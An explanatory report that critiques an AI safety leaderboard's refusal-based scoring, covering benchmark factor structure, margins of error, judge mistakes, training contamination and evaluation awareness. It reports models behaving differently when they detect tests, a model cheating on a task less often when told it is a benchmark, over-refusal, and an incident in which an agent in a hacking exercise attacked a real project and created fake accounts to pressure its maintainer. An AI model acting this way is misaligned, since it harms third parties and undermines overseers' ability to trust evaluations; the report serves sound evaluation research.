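The models were more willing to help with fraud than with cyberattacks, at 18.9% against 11.6%.

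Arena tested the models as agents, which can use tools as well as write text. When a model began by using a tool, it went on to comply 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% when it began by replying in words. In 29.5% of cases, according to ifeng, the model refused only after using a tool. A grader who read only the final answer would count those cases as refusals, even if the tool use had already caused some of the harm.

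## What a high score does and does not show about safety

A model with a high Safety Index score has refused most of the harmful requests in five tests and answered most of the harmless ones. Anyone who concludes from this that the model is safe is assuming that these two behaviors make up most of safety, that the tests measure them accurately, and that the model behaves the same way with real users.

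### Whether safety is one quality

If safety were a single quality, a model that did well on one safety benchmark would usually do well on the others. Four researchers, two of them at the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested this in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, published in August 2026. They collected answers from up to 192 models to about 5,000 prompts from eight benchmarks.

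For each benchmark, they fitted a slightly richer version of the formula that Stanford AIMS Lab used for XSTest:

p = σ(a(θ − z))

The extra number, a, measures how sharply the prompt separates better models from worse ones. A model whose ability is one unit above the prompt's difficulty has a 62% chance of the right response if a is 0.5, and a 95% chance if a is 3.

This gave each model eight abilities, one per benchmark. The researchers then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying qualities that would explain why some abilities rise and fall together. For example, if pupils who are good at algebra are usually good at geometry but no better than others at French, two qualities explain their exam marks better than one.

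Among the 134 models with complete scores, a single factor explained 47% of the variation and three factors explained 77%:

| Factor | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB (harmful requests); OR-Bench-Hard (harmless requests) in reverse |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA (common misconceptions); Do-Not-Answer (harmful requests) |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench (harmful requests); Health-ORSC (health questions) |

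The factor names are the researchers' own summaries. The data firmly show that one factor is too few, but the researchers say the data can't clearly settle whether there are two or three.

The Safety Index mostly measures refusal strictness. It may also reflect some of the contextual harm factor, which has a correlation of 0.65 with strictness. It can't serve as a measure of truthfulness, which has a correlation of 0.01 with strictness. A bank would learn almost nothing from a refusal score about whether its help desk would give customers true answers.

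Being stricter doesn't in itself make a model better, either. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Squaring these gives 45% and 59%, so roughly half of the variation in OR-Bench-Hard scores is associated with how strict the models are. Some of the rest must be noise, but some may reflect how well models tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which is the skill a good score ought to reflect.

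The study warns against averaging benchmarks that reward opposite behavior, because part of the signal cancels out. It recommends reporting the separate abilities and justifying the weights in any combined score. In the Safety Index, some cancelling is deliberate, since a score that rewarded only strictness would rank a model that refuses everything first. But the index gives refusals extra weight, so the total still partly rewards strictness, and a reader who sees only the total can't tell how much of it comes from caution and how much from the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

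Even refusing harmful requests may involve more than one behavior. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the four refusal tests in Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard. Almost every model passed almost every prompt in three of them. The fourth, HarmBench, still separated the models when a pass required a perfect mark from both AI judges. The average pass rate under that rule was 67%.

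The researchers hid a fifth of the HarmBench verdicts and tried to predict them. Their predictions were better when they gave each model separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer text, and requests to reproduce copyrighted material, rather than a single ability for all three. The copyright ability differed most from the other two, probably because reproducing a song depends on what the model has memorised as well as on whether it refuses.

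The index doesn't appear to cover copyright, so it avoids the worst of this mixing. After removing the copyright prompts, Stewart and colleagues still needed to treat direct and embedded requests as separate abilities, but separating them helped much less. In the full analysis, the two abilities had a correlation of 0.785. A model's refusal rate on plain requests is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to its rate on disguised ones, so AA-Safety-Adversarial is worth looking at separately.

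### Whether the score tracks general ability

In 2024, Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general ability. They used the word "safetywashing" for presenting ordinary gains in ability as progress on safety. A high score on such a benchmark is weak evidence of a developer's safety work, because scores would have risen anyway as models became more capable.

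Refusal tests are less open to this objection than most. A more capable model doesn't refuse more unless somebody trains it to, and without that training it may give better instructions. In the original FORTRESS results, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave much less help with dangerous requests than Gemini 2.5 Pro, a newer and more capable model.

Later evidence also suggests that safety can change independently of ability. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared language models with agents built on them for scientific work. Of the agents that were less safe than their underlying models, some scored higher than those models on GPQA, the science test, and others scored lower.

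The compliance rate, however, may improve without any extra safety work. It takes knowledge to recognise that an alarming question about a toxin comes from somebody looking for an antidote, so more capable models may wrongly refuse fewer harmless requests. Users benefit whatever the cause, but the improvement wouldn't show that the developer had become more careful.

The study of science agents also found that an agent can fail to help without refusing. One agent, DrugAgent, explicitly refused an average of only 8.7% of harmful requests, but attacks on it succeeded 1.3% of the time. In most cases, it neither refused nor gave the harmful help. A ranking by refusal rate would put DrugAgent near the bottom, although an attacker would get very little from it. A low refusal rate is therefore weaker evidence of danger than it seems, unless the AI judge has a sensible rule for useless answers.

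### Sampling error and close rankings

Suppose a model refuses 90% of 500 harmful prompts. Those prompts are a sample of all the similar requests that somebody could have written, and another 500 would give a slightly different rate. The usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.026,

where p is the refusal rate and n the number of prompts. The margin is 2.6 percentage points either way, so the rate on all such requests could plausibly be anywhere between about 87.4% and 92.6%. Several models could fit into that range, and their order within it might mean nothing.

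The margin grows as the number of prompts falls. With 50 prompts, which might be all a test has on one type of harm, it is 8.3 points. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, found that commonly used sets of harmful prompts contain only 100 to 500, and that researchers often test on fewer. In their example, a model that passes 75 of 150 prompts could have a true pass rate anywhere between 41.7% and 58.3%.

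A score that combines two rates still has a margin of error. If a model refuses 90% of 500 harmful requests and answers 85% of 500 harmless ones, an arithmetic mean with an illustrative weight of 0.7 on refusals gives a score of 88.5, with a margin of error of about 2.1 points. It is unclear how many prompts the Safety Index uses, so nobody outside the company can calculate its actual margin.

If every model gets the same prompts, a lucky or unlucky selection affects them all, so a comparison between models can be more precise than their separate margins of error suggest. The precision depends on how often two models get different verdicts on the same prompt. Suppose model A refuses 450 of 500 requests and model B refuses 460. If they differ on only ten prompts, all in B's favour, a gap that large would arise by chance about 0.2% of the time between equally good models. If they differ on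 50 prompts, 30 in B's favour and 20 in A's, it would arise about 20% of the time. The two-point gap is convincing only in the first case, but the published rates are the same in both.

Closely similar prompts widen the margin of error further. An adversarial test that disguises 50 requests in ten ways each has 500 prompts, but they are not independent. If a model always treats the ten versions of a request alike, the margin is 8.3 points, the same as for a test of 50 prompts.

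### Faulty prompts, set-ups and judges

A larger sample reduces chance error but does not correct wrong labels. Beyer and colleagues contrast a clearly harmless XSTest question, about stabbing a balloon to make it pop, with a dubious one from OR-Bench. The OR-Bench question asks how to write an email that looks like a phishing attempt, supposedly to understand the warning signs. A developer might reasonably want its model to refuse, because attackers often claim an educational purpose. That refusal is a mistake under OR-Bench's labels, and OR-Bench-AA has the same fault if it kept such prompts.

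Researchers can use item response methods to search for bad labels. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) gives an example from RM-Bench, a test of systems that judge answers. The question was why brown rice can't speak correct English. The answer marked correct invented a slang meaning for "brown rice", while the answer marked wrong rightly called the question nonsensical. A few items like that hardly affect an average, but they can change the order of models a point apart.

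The index's choice of harms avoids one common problem. Beyer and colleagues point out that some widely used tests include questions about drugs that are illegal in only some countries, and they recommend testing only content that most, if not all, developers consider harmful. Artificial Analysis follows much the same principle.

Small technical choices also affect results. Beyer and colleagues ran one type of attack against one small Llama model with several reasonable set-ups. The attack succeeded on 71% to 85% of requests with a system prompt and 47% without one. Artificial Analysis reaches proprietary models through their developers' endpoints but sets up the open-weight models itself. If an open-weight model needs a special message format and Artificial Analysis gets it slightly wrong, the model's score could be misleading.

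Then there are the AI judges. The graders that FAR.AI used for its leaderboard missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of safe answers. If h is the true share of harmful answers, graders with these error rates would report

0.764h + 0.023(1 − h).

| True share of harmful answers | Share the graders would report |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.7% |
| 1% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 9.7% |
| 40% | 31.9% |

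The judge's errors make bad models look better and very good models look worse, and they nearly cancel out for a model that gives harmful answers about 10% of the time. They also make the best models harder to tell apart. A model that gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time would appear only about 0.4 points ahead of one that does so 1% of the time. The Safety Index's judges may be better or worse than FAR.AI's, but any judge that sometimes mistakes a safe answer for a harmful one has this effect.

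Judges' verdicts and models' answers can also vary from one run to the next. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports tests that sent the same prompts to the same services more than once. With a classifier as the judge, the verdict changed on a median of 2.8% of prompts. With a judge that measured how similar an answer was to reference answers, it changed on 25%. One service's results on a third of the TruthfulQA prompts differed from those two months earlier, far more than its ordinary variation, so the model behind the name had probably changed. Because a model can change without any announcement, a published score may no longer apply to the service it names.

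MLCommons states several of these limits next to its AILuminate results. Its *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* warns of substantial uncertainty from the choice of prompts, errors by the judging models and variation in a system's answers to the same prompt. It also notes that the prompts are artificial and that the benchmark doesn't test longer conversations. A similar note beside the Safety Index, with a margin of error for each score, would keep readers from taking tiny gaps between scores seriously.

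### Training on public questions

Four of the index's five tests come from public evaluations, so a developer could train its model on the prompts that Artificial Analysis uses, or on close copies of them. This can happen by accident, because developers collect training text from the web, where popular test questions end up. It is unclear whether this has affected any model in the ranking.

Leaked questions are a slightly different problem for refusal tests than for mathematics exams, where memorising the answers teaches no mathematics. A model that has learned to refuse 500 published requests for weapons does refuse those 500, and probably some similar ones. But it may refuse fewer new requests than its score implies. For example, it might refuse the published wording of a request about nerve agents but answer a new version.

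To check whether a model has learned the test, Artificial Analysis could write new prompts of the same type and difficulty as the public ones and compare the two refusal rates. A model that refused 98% of the public prompts but only 85% of the new ones would almost certainly have learned the test. The company's adversarial test can't replace this comparison, even if its prompts are secret, because a lower refusal rate on it might only mean that disguised requests are harder to refuse.

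A second check is whether a model's pattern of right and wrong responses is plausible for its ability. A teacher would be suspicious of a pupil who solved the hardest problems but failed the easiest. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* uses a statistic to measure how improbable a model's pattern is, given its ability. The researchers used it to look for models that behave differently when they detect a test, not to look for leaked questions.

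### Models that notice they are being tested

Many recent models can tell that a conversation is probably a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found it in several Chinese models, including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and that the models adjusted their behaviour. Anthropic has found it in its own models. In an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, it judged that the model had treated the situation as a test, and let that affect a real choice, in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.

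Those figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong. According to the post, Anthropic reported how often the awareness influenced a choice but gave little or no estimate of how much it changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

There is some evidence from elsewhere on how models behave when told they are being tested, but it is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another LessWrong writer, peralice (2026), gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the result very tentative,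 and it comes from a single task.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. They found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for did change the results, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions.

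Both studies were about agents doing long tasks. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) is closer to the Safety Index because it measured refusals. The researchers took cases in which a model had remarked, while reasoning, that it might be in a test, and had the model continue with the remark either kept or removed. In the comparison they consider closest to a clean before-and-after test, a remark about a safety test raised the refusal rate by 3.9 percentage points. A remark about a test of ability made no significant difference. The researchers caution that the groups they compared may differ in other ways.

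An effect of that size could matter a lot for a safe model. If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests in a test but would refuse only 86% of the same requests from real users, its rate of harmful answers would rise from 10% to 14%, an increase of two fifths. The effect might also differ between models, which would distort the ranking as well as the scores.

Refusal tests have one advantage over tests of AI agents because they can use exactly the same message a criminal could send. To test an agent, researchers have to build an imitation of an office or a computer network, and small flaws can reveal that it is a test. A model that refuses a blunt request for a nerve agent because it looks like a test question will also refuse a criminal who asks in the same words.

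A high score may not carry over to real requests that look different from test prompts. An attacker might spread a harmful request over an hour of ordinary conversation, make spelling mistakes and claim a plausible job, so that nothing resembles a benchmark. The model might then refuse less often than it did in the test. The compliance rate could similarly overstate how often the model answers harmless requests. A model may recognise a question about how to "kill" a computer program as a common test of over-refusal and answer it, yet still refuse a customer's less familiar harmless question.

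Artificial Analysis could look for some of these effects in the answers it already has. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* reports an experiment in which models were told to behave with maximum caution during a test, sometimes on every prompt and sometimes only on certain ones. A statistic for detecting improbable patterns of answers caught 90% or more of the selective cases, but only 35% of the cases in which the model was cautious throughout. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier results raised detection to at least 94% for every type. The first check alone wrongly flagged about one in ten honest models. The cautious models were following an instruction, however, and a model that had learned this behavior in training might be harder to catch.

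OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests as one of three methods. The other two are monitoring models during training and real use, and audits in which somebody tries to provoke bad behaviour. An outside company can do little of the monitoring because it can't see what customers ask. A buyer's nearest substitute is to try the model on their organisation's own past requests.

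### Harm without a harmful request

A test of refusals can't catch the kind of incident that Artificial Analysis cites when introducing the index, as one well-documented case shows.

In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of several models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the task, a common type of security exercise, the model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and the filters that normally block dangerous hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

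In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The institute says no real-world harm resulted but calls the incident serious.

Nobody had asked Mythos 5 to attack the maintainer. The request was for an authorised exercise, so a refusal test would probably have classed it as harmless and counted the model's willingness to help as a success. The model did wrong in the steps it chose while carrying out the exercise, which a test of single requests and answers doesn't measure.

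Mythos 5's answers to questions weren't a reliable guide to its actions, either. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers. A model can therefore correctly say in a chat that an action would cause harm, and still take that action when it has a goal and the tools to reach it.

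Refusals still matter despite the incident. A criminal could ask an agent to pressure a maintainer into accepting bad code, and a model that refused would stop that attempt. The ordinary hacking filters might also have stopped some of what Mythos 5 did. But AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) says that developers can't yet guarantee that agents will always behave as intended, and a refusal score doesn't measure how often they fail to.

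Measuring that would take a different kind of test. The tester would have to give each model tools, a legitimate task and a tempting way to overstep, then examine every action as well as the final answer. Such runs are slow and expensive, and small numbers of them give rough results. The 9 runs out of 43 amount to 21%, with a margin of error of about 12 points either way. Doing enough runs to rank 56 models would take much more work than sending each model a set of prompts.

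Artificial Analysis doesn't claim to have done this. It calls the index "just a starting point", which is a fair answer to the criticism that it is incomplete, and a modest test that the company can run on dozens of models is more useful than an ideal one that nobody runs. But the stronger adversarial techniques it plans to add wouldn't capture what happened at AISI, because they still start from a harmful request. Of the risks the company plans to cover later, malicious tool calls are the closest to what happened there.
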